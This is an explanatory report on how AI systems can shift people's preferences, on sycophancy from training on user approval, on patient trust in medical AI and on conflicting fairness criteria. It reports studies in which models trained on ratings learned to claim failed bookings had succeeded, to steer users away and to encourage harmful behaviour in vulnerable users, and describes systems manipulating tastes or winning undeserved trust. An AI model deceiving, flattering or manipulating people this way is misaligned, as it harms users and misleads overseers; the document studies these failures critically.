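| ParetoUD | All the tastes the reader could come to have | Depends on the alternative to the system |

Real-time reward is close to what recommender systems maximise when they count clicks, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. A system can increase this reward by changing what people want. In one of the paper's examples, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first step scores −100, because Bob doesn't want this, but every later conspiracy scores +100, so the total soon becomes positive. Final reward is even more permissive, because it ignores Bob's original objection. The paper compares it to the usual way of training language models, in which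 people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

Initial reward protects our reader. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one and pull him back if he starts to have doubts. The paper calls this lock-in. Initial reward can also push people into changes they will hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition talks him into becoming one. He then can't stand being a poet, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because only his original ambition counts.

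Natural shifts reward doesn't hold people to their original preferences, since it allows for changes that would have happened anyway. But it doesn't help Derek, who would have gone on wanting to be a poet if the assistant had left him alone. It also gives the system no credit for helping someone develop better preferences than they would have reached by themselves. Constrained real-time reward does protect Derek, but only by banning all influence on preferences. That ban would stop a tutor from changing what a pupil enjoys reading, which is part of a tutor's job, and in most of the paper's examples it leaves inaction as the system's only option.

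Myopic reward gives the right answer for our reader only because the gripping feed starts badly. If the feed scored 7 on the first day, a myopic system would choose it. Clickbait similarly pleases people at first and then makes them distrust the whole site, which is one reason YouTube explored planning further ahead. Myopic systems are also worse at anything that takes several steps. Privileged reward could work well if the designers chose the right standard, but choosing that standard is the original problem. Even a good choice may not be enough, since a system can help Derek pursue his ambition and still turn him against it.

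ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, is the paper's own proposal. A policy qualifies only if it does at least as well as having no system, by every set of tastes the person could come to have. Among the qualifying policies, the system picks one that no other beats by some tastes without doing worse by others. Suppose the informative feed scores 3 a day by the new tastes, and having no feed scores 0 by either set. The informative feed then totals 18 by the old tastes and 9 by the new, while the gripping feed totals 12 and 30. Both qualify and neither beats the other by both sets of tastes, so ParetoUD allows either. But if the reader would have read the informative feed anyway, the gripping feed no longer qualifies, because by the old tastes it totals 12 and the informative feed totals 18.

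In Bob's case, only doing nothing qualifies. Kanwal and Tran expect that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice, which makes it too cautious to be much use. Inaction is also hard to define in a hospital. An agent that leaves a patient on the waiting list has made a decision about her, and she may adapt to the wait.

Carroll and colleagues are nevertheless cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of how to treat someone whose preferences change. A capable language model may have learned some of this ability from text. But developers often train the model further on signs of approval, and that training can weaken the ability.

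### Training on users' approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, or too ready to agree with or flatter people. It validated users' doubts and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The standard evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

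OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but no test before release checked for it. It is hard to isolate the cause because OpenAI made several changes at once, and the company presented its explanation as an early assessment.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of training under more controlled conditions in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took small language models already trained to be safe and trained them further on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked for help booking a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when they heard about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip. A hospital that trained a booking agent on patients' ratings would give it the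 same incentive.

In simulated therapy conversations, only some users were set up to reward bad advice. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves. It exploited these vulnerable users by encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use, and behaved properly with everyone else.

The fixes helped only partly. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, made little difference. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, and it stopped the booking model from lying about success. But the model then steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the trained models. The researchers used simulated users and chose settings where they expected trouble, so the results show that such training can go wrong,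 but not how often.

Real users' ratings give some reason for concern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated interactions, those with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

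This doesn't prove that people like being led astray, because users rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. The researchers also tested one of Anthropic's reward models on 360 prompts designed to lead a model to take over the user's judgment. Choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed how often this happened, so the reward model neither encouraged nor discouraged the behaviour much.

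It is also unclear which part of training makes models sycophantic. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier evidence was mostly observational and didn't separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the method used to maximise it. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training with a reward model. The paper proposes a correction that stops training from increasing agreement with the user's stance, while changing the model as little as possible.

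### What flattery does to people

The most detailed evidence comes from experiments on personal advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

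In one experiment, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that either affirmed what they had done or didn't. Those who talked to the affirming model rated themselves about 25% higher on being in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would return. In another experiment, telling people that the advice came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not weaken its effect on their judgment.

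These experiments compared affirmation with disapproval, so part of the gap may come from the disapproving model making people more contrite. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues added a neutral model and followed people for longer in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI at all. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship, over three weeks.

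People normally preferred to take such problems to friends and family. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the group that used a sycophantic AI than in the group that used a neutral one. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), although it spent no less time with other people. The researchers' analysis suggests that friends and family seemed less appealing compared with an AI that seemed almost as understanding.

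The effects are small, and the researchers deliberately chose topics on which uncritical support could do harm. The sycophantic model also didn't make people's mood measurably worse than the other models did. But the study comes close to measuring what the feed example describes. People rated the sycophantic model highest after their conversations, but some of its negative effects showed up in how they felt about everyone else, which a developer who looked only at the ratings would have missed.

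### Asking again, limiting influence and waiting for endorsement

The simplest remedy is to keep asking people what they want. A hospital could check every three months whether a patient still wants the operation, which would catch many changes due to illness or circumstances. Asking works less well when the system has caused the change. As Carroll and colleagues point out, once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he will tell anyone who asks that he wants more conspiracies. Asking can also shape the answer. A hospital could reduce both problems by having someone other than the agent ask, always in the same words, and by keeping earlier answers so that staff can see when a preference has changed and ask why.

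After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let them control more of how ChatGPT behaves. Looking further ahead should help with anything people come to regret, such as clickbait. But in the feed example, the gripping feed wins because the system looks further ahead. Giving users control may not help much either. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles of AI, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, but they were more likely to say that it understood them best.

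Kanwal and Tran propose direct limits on a system's influence over a person's preferences. At each moment, the designer measures how far the preferences expected under the system are from those expected under a baseline, which could be minimal intervention or, for a teaching system, a human tutor. One limit caps this distance at any moment, and another caps its total over time.

The details of this proposal need work. The total counts the distance again at every step, so a pupil who learned to love poetry in the first week would use up more of the budget every week afterwards. The formula also averages over possible outcomes before comparing them, so a system that was equally likely to make someone bolder or more timid could be measured as having no influence. Somebody also has to set the caps and choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that these choices involve value judgments,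 and that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose existing preferences come from addiction, for example.

They also want the person to endorse the outcome later, by the preferences the person has at that point. On its own, this has the same weakness as final reward, since a system could pass by changing those preferences. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest that the worry is realistic. Users who had sent messages that Claude wrote for them often regretted it, and their approval was well below average. Where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, approval stayed above average, presumably because they hadn't noticed. Later endorsement can therefore miss mistakes that have changed how people see things, even if it catches the ones they recognise.

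Kanwal and Tran partly guard against this by combining endorsement with the limits on influence and a rule that the system must not make people's factual beliefs less accurate. That rule would catch an agent that exaggerated the risks of surgery to patients, but not one that told them only true stories about people who were happy without surgery, unless someone also checked what patients had come to believe about their own chances.

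Another safeguard is to get people's agreement before trying to change their preferences. A patient who joins a programme to stop smoking has said which preference she wants to lose, so an assistant that helps her lose it serves her even on days when she wants a cigarette. This works well for changes that people can foresee and ask for, but it doesn't settle what the assistant should do if she says, six months later, that she has thought it over and would rather smoke.

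## Does better performance win people's trust?

A patient who asks an AI assistant to help her stop smoking relies on it to be competent and to act in her interest. Better performance makes it more competent, but doesn't obviously make it act in her interest. People become much more willing to use a medical AI when researchers tell them that it is accurate. But they also care about who runs the system, who checks it and whether anyone tells them it is being used, and better performance alone doesn't improve any of these.

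### Accuracy, goodwill and obligation

On the simplest view, people trust a system when they are confident that it will perform well, so developers can win trust by making it accurate. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) quotes two writers who come close to this view. Alex John London argues that anyone who wants stakeholders' trust must treat a system's accuracy, compared with the alternatives, as "a central concern", though he doesn't call it the only one. Zachary Lipton argues only that a sufficiently accurate model should be trustworthy if trust is simply confidence in a model's performance.

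Hatherley argues that confidence in performance isn't enough for trust. A burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday may rely on her to do it again, but it would be odd to say he trusts her. A man with a chronic illness who has seen the same doctor for 15 years does trust that doctor to help with his pain. Both men are confident about what someone else will do, so something other than confidence must explain why only the patient trusts.

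Some philosophers, such as Annette Baier, think trusting people means relying on their goodwill and not just on their dependable habits. Others think trust involves obligation. Relying on a doctor means predicting what the doctor will do, while trusting a doctor means thinking that the doctor ought to do it, and patients can blame a doctor who fails them. Hatherley argues that people can rely on an AI system, as they rely on the sun to rise, but can't trust it, because it has no motives and can't take the blame.

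This disagreement is partly about what "trust" means. If it means a willingness to rely on something that could fail, patients can trust software, though Hatherley would call that reliance. But the argument also raises a practical problem, because a patient needs to know that a scheduling agent is reliable at something she wants, not just at filling operating theatres. Manzini and colleagues, cited in *Do You Trust the Process?* (Balepur, Pei and Sundaram, 2025), treat justified trust in an AI assistant as depending on both its competence and its alignment.

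Alignment could partly substitute for goodwill, even if the agent has no motives. The hospital could publish the agent's objective, accept responsibility for its mistakes and let patients appeal. Hatherley sets aside trust in institutions, but many patients would probably rely on the agent because they trust the hospital that chose it. In England, the coalition that urged hospitals to refuse the NHS's data platform objected to the supplier, and a more accurate scheduling tool wouldn't have resolved that objection.

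Hatherley's worry becomes more serious if AI outperforms doctors. A stethoscope doesn't threaten a patient's trust in the doctor, because the doctor interprets what it picks up. But doctors who know that a system makes better diagnoses than they do should arguably defer to it. The patient would still be talking to someone who cares about her and can take the blame, but the system would be making the judgment.

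### Why not aim for as much trust as possible?

An accurate system improves decisions only when people follow it. Suppose hospital planners who decide alone make the right choice 60% of the time. If they follow a 90% accurate system in half of all cases and decide the rest alone, they are right in 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 60% = 75% of cases. If they instead follow an 80% accurate system in 90% of cases, they are right in 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78%. The less accurate system gives better results because the planners follow it more often. The more accurate one would give better results only if they followed it in over 60% of cases.

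Even when a system is more accurate than planners overall, always following it may not give the best results, because few systems are equally good at everything. Suppose that out of 100 cases, 80 are routine and 20 unusual, and that a system is right in 90% of the routine cases but only 40% of the unusual ones. On their own, the planners are right 60% of the time on both. If they always follow the system, they get 72 + 8 = 80 cases right. If they follow it only in routine cases, they get 72 + 12 = 84. This is why designers usually aim for calibrated trust, which in this example means relying on the system only for routine cases.

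In interviews for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, one clinician described the right attitude as "trust, but verify", and a nurse reported trusting AI only 50% and still going through the reasoning. In the accompanying survey, 79% agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases their trust, but only 47% agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate.

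Sceptical clinicians can still be poorly calibrated. A nurse who trusted every system 50% would trust the good ones too little and the bad ones too much. An explanation improves calibration only if it helps clinicians notice when the answer is wrong. If it makes right and wrong answers equally convincing, it will raise trust and may make decisions worse.

### AI improved, but attitudes cooled

Medical AI has become very capable, at least in simulations. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company's diagnostic system was right on 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The study didn't establish whether real patients would do better, but EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case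 Benchmark* (2026) reports that the company plans a hospital study.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%. Overall trust was still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024, however. The share who thought AI gave worse medical advice than people do has also fallen by five points since 2023, so trust and perceived ability both rose slightly over the three years, despite the recent drop in trust.

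Opinion about medical AI has hardly improved. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, in which 60% were uncomfortable with AI being part of their own care for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. An earlier Pew survey also found 60% uncomfortable, but 39% comfortable, according to IT-Online. The drop in comfort may partly reflect different answer options, since about a tenth of people in the later survey gave neither answer, while almost everyone in the earlier one gave one or the other. *Americans may be losing trust for AI in health care* (HealthDay, 2026) reports a separate poll in which the share of Americans open to AI as part of their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42%.

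Public opinion can look stable overall while age groups move in opposite directions. Pew found Americans evenly split on whether AI would lead to better or worse health, much as in 2022. But the share of under-30s who expected worse health rose from 29% to 45%, while the share of over-65s who expected better health rose by 8 points to 42%.

This evidence doesn't directly test whether better performance wins trust. Most people have probably never heard of Microsoft's results, and patients won't trust AI more because of improvements they don't know about. Gallup's question was also about businesses rather than the technology. Someone could reasonably think that AI has become excellent at assessing claims and still trust an insurer less for using it.

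### Disclosure, control and human review

Pew's respondents were more open to AI for some tasks than for others. For translation, 52% were open to AI with a final human review and another 26% to AI on its own. Solid majorities also accepted AI for scheduling, again mostly with human review. For decisions on insurance claims, only 5% would accept AI on its own, and 46% didn't want it involved at all.

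A hospital with a scheduling agent can take only limited encouragement from that result. People who accept software that books appointments may feel differently about software that decides who has surgery first. Pew didn't ask about that kind of decision, which allocates something scarce, as an insurance decision does.

People also want to know when AI is involved. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports from the same survey that 72% consider it extremely or very important for a provider to tell them. Most want to know if AI helps make a diagnosis (81%), or even if it only schedules an appointment (56%). About half (53%) think they have little or no say over whether providers use AI in their care, and 63% want more say.

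Many patients can't calibrate their trust in medical AI because they don't know whether they are relying on it. When asked whether a provider had used AI in their care, 46% weren't sure and 16% said yes. Of those who said yes, only 22% thought they understood very or extremely well how the provider had used it.

Human oversight seems to matter even to people who are fairly comfortable with AI. Thompson (2026) reports in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* that patients were more comfortable than doctors with such decisions, but only as long as human oversight remained. That is good news for AI's acceptance, but the quality of the oversight matters, because a planner who approves 200 schedule changes in an hour reassures patients while giving them little protection.

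### What does rising use reveal?

People keep using AI more, regardless of the opinions they give pollsters. In August 2024, 33% of American adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they had used an AI chatbot. In June 2026, 1,919 of its 3,488 respondents used chatbots, or 55% before weighting, though the questions may have differed. Half of these users had used a chatbot to work out what was causing their symptoms.

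One could argue that this behaviour is better evidence of trust than any survey answer, because people take a real risk when they let a chatbot decide whether they need a doctor and none when they complain to a pollster. On this view, the surveys mostly measure a general unease that disappears when people have a problem to solve.

But use shows only that AI seemed better than the alternatives people had at the time. PBS describes an assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week and asks chatbots whether a symptom is worth taking time off for. It also reports that younger and lower-income people have used AI to fill gaps in their care. In Pew's survey, adults under 30 and those with lower incomes were more likely to expect AI to make health worse than to make it better. These are different surveys, and the pessimists may not be the heavy users, but it seems likely that some people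 rely on chatbots they seriously doubt because a doctor is too expensive or too hard to see.

Choosing to use a chatbot also differs from having a hospital use AI on you. A chatbot user can ask again, ignore the answer or see a doctor anyway. In a poll that PBS cites, about 8 in 10 Americans had sought health information from a professional in the past year, compared with about 3 in 10 from AI tools. A patient can't ignore an AI agent's decision to move their operation. So people aren't contradicting themselves when they use AI more but trust institutions less to use it on them.

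### Experiments on accuracy and disclosure

Experiments can separate these influences by changing one fact at a time. In *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, Chen and Cui (2025) gave 1,762 Americans a description of "Doctor M", a doctor with average experience. They randomly varied only what it said about AI, then asked how likely people were to seek the doctor's help, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.63 when the description said the doctor didn't use AI, 0.50 when it didn't mention AI, 0.34 when it said the doctor used AI moderately and 0.30 when it said extensively. Trust in the doctor also fell, both as a professional and as a person.

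The aversion was similar across ages, education levels and political parties. It was weaker among people who often used AI themselves, which might mean that experience builds trust, or that people who like AI use it more. The experiment dates from June 2024. It used ChatGPT as its example and included no information about the AI's accuracy, so some participants may have pictured a doctor typing their symptoms into a chatbot and copying the answer.

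Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, did specify accuracy. They asked 3,000 Americans to imagine having a rash that an AI would diagnose from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of visits and picked one from each pair. The researchers then used conjoint analysis to estimate how much each feature of a visit changed the chance that someone would choose it.

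| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information on data | +11.9 |
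| Approval by the federal regulator | No approval | +11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known medical centre | No certification | +11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | +7.8 |

Participants' ratings of how much they would trust the diagnosis followed much the same pattern. These results are the best evidence here that accuracy wins trust, but the largest figure comes from comparing the best AI with one worse than an ordinary doctor, which no hospital should be using. Going from an AI as good as a general practitioner to one better than a specialist adds 13.4 points, less than having a clinician present does. A hospital with a decent AI might therefore win over more patients by keeping a clinician in the room than by buying a better AI.

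One result suggests that people's trust was poorly calibrated. Participants were no less likely to choose an AI trained mostly on data from white, wealthy men than one they knew nothing about, even though skin conditions can look different on darker skin. They may have assumed that undisclosed data would be just as skewed, or not seen why the skew mattered.

The two experiments are compatible. When people hear only that a doctor uses AI, many seem to expect little of it, and when they hear that it beats specialists, they become much keener on it. But every visit in the second experiment involved AI, so it can't show whether people would prefer a visit with an AI that beats specialists to one with a doctor who doesn't use AI. The participants also had no reason to doubt the performance claims, whereas real patients would have to decide whether to believe the hospital.

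Other evidence suggests that confidence in AI's abilities isn't enough to win trust. Patients in *Patient Perceptions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey about clinical trial documents, were confident in AI's abilities but didn't necessarily trust it. They trusted documents most when humans worked alone and least when AI did. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) found that trust depended both on whether a professional or a language model wrote the information and on which of them was labeled as the author. Performance can't explain the label's effect, because a label doesn't change the quality of the text.

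Older research asked whether people generally avoid algorithms (algorithm aversion) or prefer them (algorithm appreciation). The answer depended heavily on the algorithm's role. In one study that Chen and Cui cite, 94% of patients would accept AI assistance in skin cancer screening, but only 41% would accept AI on its own.

According to the disclosure results, most patients want to know about AI, but telling them may make them trust their doctor less. A hospital could protect that trust by saying nothing, much as the Dutch planner did by inventing an emergency. But if patients would withdraw their trust on learning how the hospital works, silence only delays that loss. The rash experiment suggests it would be better to tell patients about the AI together with its measured accuracy and who checks its work.

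### A simulation that tracks trust

If trust affects whether people accept a decision, a system could take it into account when deciding. Balepur and colleagues simulated this with reinforcement learning. An organisation has a limited budget for providing something like solar panels to a community of 15 households over 25 rounds. Each household has a trust level between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of accepting what the organisation offers. After each round, its trust changes by this rule:

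new trust = 0.5 × old trust + 0.5 × (0.8 × benefit + 0.2 × fairness)

Benefit is the average quality of the services the household has accepted so far. Fairness is how equally the household and its neighbours have benefited, and it equals 1 when all have benefited the same amount. If a household has trust of 0.6, benefit of 0.1 and fairness of 0.9, its trust would fall to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (0.08 + 0.18) = 0.43. The household would then be less likely to accept the next offer, even a good one.

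The organisation's own score combines how well it serves the community with how much of its budget it saves. The researchers varied the weight on saving and compared three versions of the system:

- A trust-blind version ignored trust.
- A trust-aware version knew every household's initial trust.
- A learned-trust version started with a neutral estimate of 0.5 for everyone and adjusted it as households accepted or refused. After one acceptance the estimate first rose to two-thirds, and after one refusal it fell to one-third.

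Knowing people's trust helped the organisation mainly when it valued saving and serving equally and average initial trust was below about two-thirds. The trust-aware version then scored higher than the trust-blind one, but the community didn't become fairer or more trusting. Balepur and colleagues suspect that the system used this information to skip households that were likely to refuse. When initial trust was higher, the trust-aware version produced more fairness and trust, probably by offering everyone better services, but the organisation scored lower because it saved less. At other weights on saving, knowing people's trust made no consistent difference.

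The learned-trust version usually produced more fairness and trust than the trust-blind one, but again lowered the organisation's score. It is a little surprising that a system with less information treated people better. The researchers attribute this to its cautious estimates, which avoided extremes and so made it less likely to give up on anyone. In a hospital, an agent that knew exactly which patients distrusted it might stop offering them short-notice slots, while one that was unsure would keep offering them.

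These results depend heavily on the paper's assumptions. The organisation can share out at most 1 unit of quality per round, so the average benefit can't exceed 1/15. By the formula above, average trust must end up at no more than 0.8 × 1/15 + 0.2, or about 0.25, even if it started at 0.8. If the organisation gave everyone an equal share of almost nothing, average trust would still end up at about 0.20. In the simulation, generosity therefore has almost no effect on trust, which is unlikely to be true of real communities. Balepur and colleagues used no data from real people, and they plan interviews to check their assumptions.

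### Could a system win trust it doesn't deserve?

A system that can predict trust and benefits from being trusted may learn to gain trust in whatever way is easiest. Leaving trust out of the objective doesn't prevent this. The simulated organisation earned no points for trust itself, but trust led people to accept its services, which did earn points.

Households in the simulation judge fairness only by what their neighbours get, so isolated households stayed relatively trusting even when they received little. An organisation could exploit this to win undeserved trust by treating people equally within each neighbourhood while neglecting some neighbourhoods altogether. Balepur and colleagues don't report that their system did this, but they warn that an organisation with bad intentions could use such an algorithm to harm a community and still succeed by its own measure.

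Bracic and colleagues note that patients usually can't judge medical performance, and that their trust in clinicians is associated more with perceived empathy and communication than with competence. A scheduling agent could therefore gain more of patients' trust by sending warm messages than by making better schedules, just as flattering chatbots gained trust while giving worse advice.

This is a good objection to rewarding a system for trust, but a weaker one to measuring trust. A hospital that doesn't know which patients distrust its agent can't find out why. The benefit of measuring depends on how the hospital uses the information. If refusals lead staff to offer a conversation with a planner, or to discover that the agent keeps giving some patients impossible dates, patients may come to trust the agent for good reasons.

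A hospital can also test whether extra trust is deserved by checking whether people rely on the agent more when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose the agent gives planners 100 test recommendations, 90 of them right, and the planners are right in 60% of the cases they decide alone. At first they follow 83 of the right recommendations and 2 of the wrong ones, and decide the other 15 cases alone, so they get 83 + 9 = 92 right. Then an update makes the agent's explanations more persuasive. The planners now follow 86 of the right recommendations and 9 of the wrong ones, and get 86 + 3 = 89 right. They rely on the agent in 95 cases instead of 85, but make worse decisions. A survey that measured only their trust in the agent would have made the update look like a success.

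Patients can't run such a test themselves, so they depend on someone else to run it and publish the results. In the rash experiment, approval by a regulator or a respected medical centre made people more willing to choose the AI. But they saw only that the AI had approval, not how thoroughly anyone had checked it, so a careless certifier could have won just as much trust.

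## Whose standard of fairness should a system apply?

Before anyone can certify an AI system as fair, someone has to choose a test of fairness. There are several reasonable tests, and a system that passes one will often fail another. Greater accuracy reduces this conflict but removes it only if the system makes no mistakes. The people affected often disagree about which test to use, and their choices often differ from those of the AI models that might apply it.

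### Why fairness criteria conflict

Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent predicts which patients will miss their operation, and double-books the slots of those it flags. A flagged patient who does turn up may wait for hours, so a wrong flag does some harm. Four numbers describe how the agent treats a group of patients:

- The base rate, p, is the share of the group who would miss their operation.
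- Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flagged patients who would miss it.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients who would turn up but get flagged anyway.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of patients who would miss it but don't get flagged.

These numbers constrain each other. In a group of N patients, pN would miss their operation, and the agent correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which at a precision of 0.8 means one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N patients who would have turned up gives the false positive rate:

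FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this equation to show that if two groups have different base rates, a system with the same precision for both can't also have the same false positive and false negative rates for both. Here is an example with 1,000 patients in each group, a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2. The base rates are unrealistically high to keep the sums simple.

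| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would miss their operation | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Would turn up | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A reliable patient in group A is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B. The hospital could bring group A's rate down to 5%, but only by letting either precision or the false negative rate differ between the groups. If it kept precision at 0.8, the agent would have to miss 80% of group A's no-shows. If it kept the false negative rate at 0.2, group A's precision would have to rise to 94%. A flag would then be stronger evidence of a no-show in group A than in group B, which would give planners a reason to treat flagged patients differently depending on their group.

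A better agent would help both groups. With a precision of 0.95 and a false negative rate of 0.05, the false positive rate falls to 5% in group A and 1.25% in the other group. Far fewer patients suffer, but group A's rate is still four times as high.

This arithmetic explains a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Chouldechova showed that the unequal error rates followed from this equal precision, because 51% of black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants. If precision and false negative rates were equal across the groups, that difference would make the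 false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than white ones, which widened the gap.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that express a probability. The first of its three conditions is calibration, which means that in each group, about 30% of the people with a score of 30% turn out positive. The other two are that the groups have the same average score among people who turn out positive, and the same average score among people who don't. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so a hospital couldn't avoid the trade-off by giving the job back to human planners. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends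 the analysis from particular combinations of criteria to any finite checklist.

How much this matters depends on the size of the gap between base rates. If the base rates in the hospital example were 22% and 20%, the false positive rates would be 5.6% and 5%, and few people would object. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which many models came close to satisfying several conflicting criteria at once, which suggests that the practical problem is often smaller than the theorems imply. But Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even approximately meeting all three of their fairness conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) argues that the useful question for designers and regulators is how much unfairness of each type a system produces.

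People may also change their behaviour in response to how a system classifies them, which changes the base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) finds that a system could then satisfy the conflicting criteria together, but only if the same classification had different consequences for different groups. The hospital might have to double-book flagged patients from group A but only phone those from group B. Most people would probably find that harder to accept than the original inequality.

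### Do all the criteria matter equally?

The conflict would be less serious if some of the criteria didn't matter. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that most of them aren't necessary for fairness. In a simple version of his example, everyone in one room has a coin with a 60% chance of landing heads, and everyone in another room has a coin with a 40% chance. Each coin is labeled with its chance, and an algorithm reads the label and predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%. In the first room it predicts heads for everyone, so its false positive rate is 100%. In the second it never predicts heads, so the rate is 0%. Yet it's hard to see whom the algorithm has treated unfairly, since it read every label correctly and applied the same rule to everyone.

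Hedden's example shows that unequal error rates don't prove unfairness. Its implications are less clear for real systems, where nobody can read a person's true chance off a label. According to a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the criteria aren't necessary for every system, but Hedden's argument doesn't apply to most systems in use today. Calibration, which Hedden's example doesn't rule out, has critics too. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* points out that people don't normally think a lack of calibration makes hiring unfair, and finds no reason to hold algorithms to a different standard.

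Another, more practical reply is to check the data before accepting the trade-off. *Disciplining deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024), which is mainly about the supposed conflict between accuracy and fairness, argues that a mathematical trade-off needn't reflect a real conflict between values. A system often predicts a stand-in for what people care about, and the stand-in can be less accurate for some groups than others. The hospital, for example, might record a patient as a no-show when the appointment letter went to an old address. If this happened more often in group A, whose members might move house more, part of the gap in base rates would be the hospital's fault. Better records would make the system both fairer and more accurate.

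That won't always work, because some base rates really differ. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes that practitioners have to choose openly which trade-off to make, depending on the context. In cancer screening, a hospital might care most about missing as few cases as possible in every group. When double-booking appointments, it might care more about which patients have to wait.

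### What customers think is a fair price

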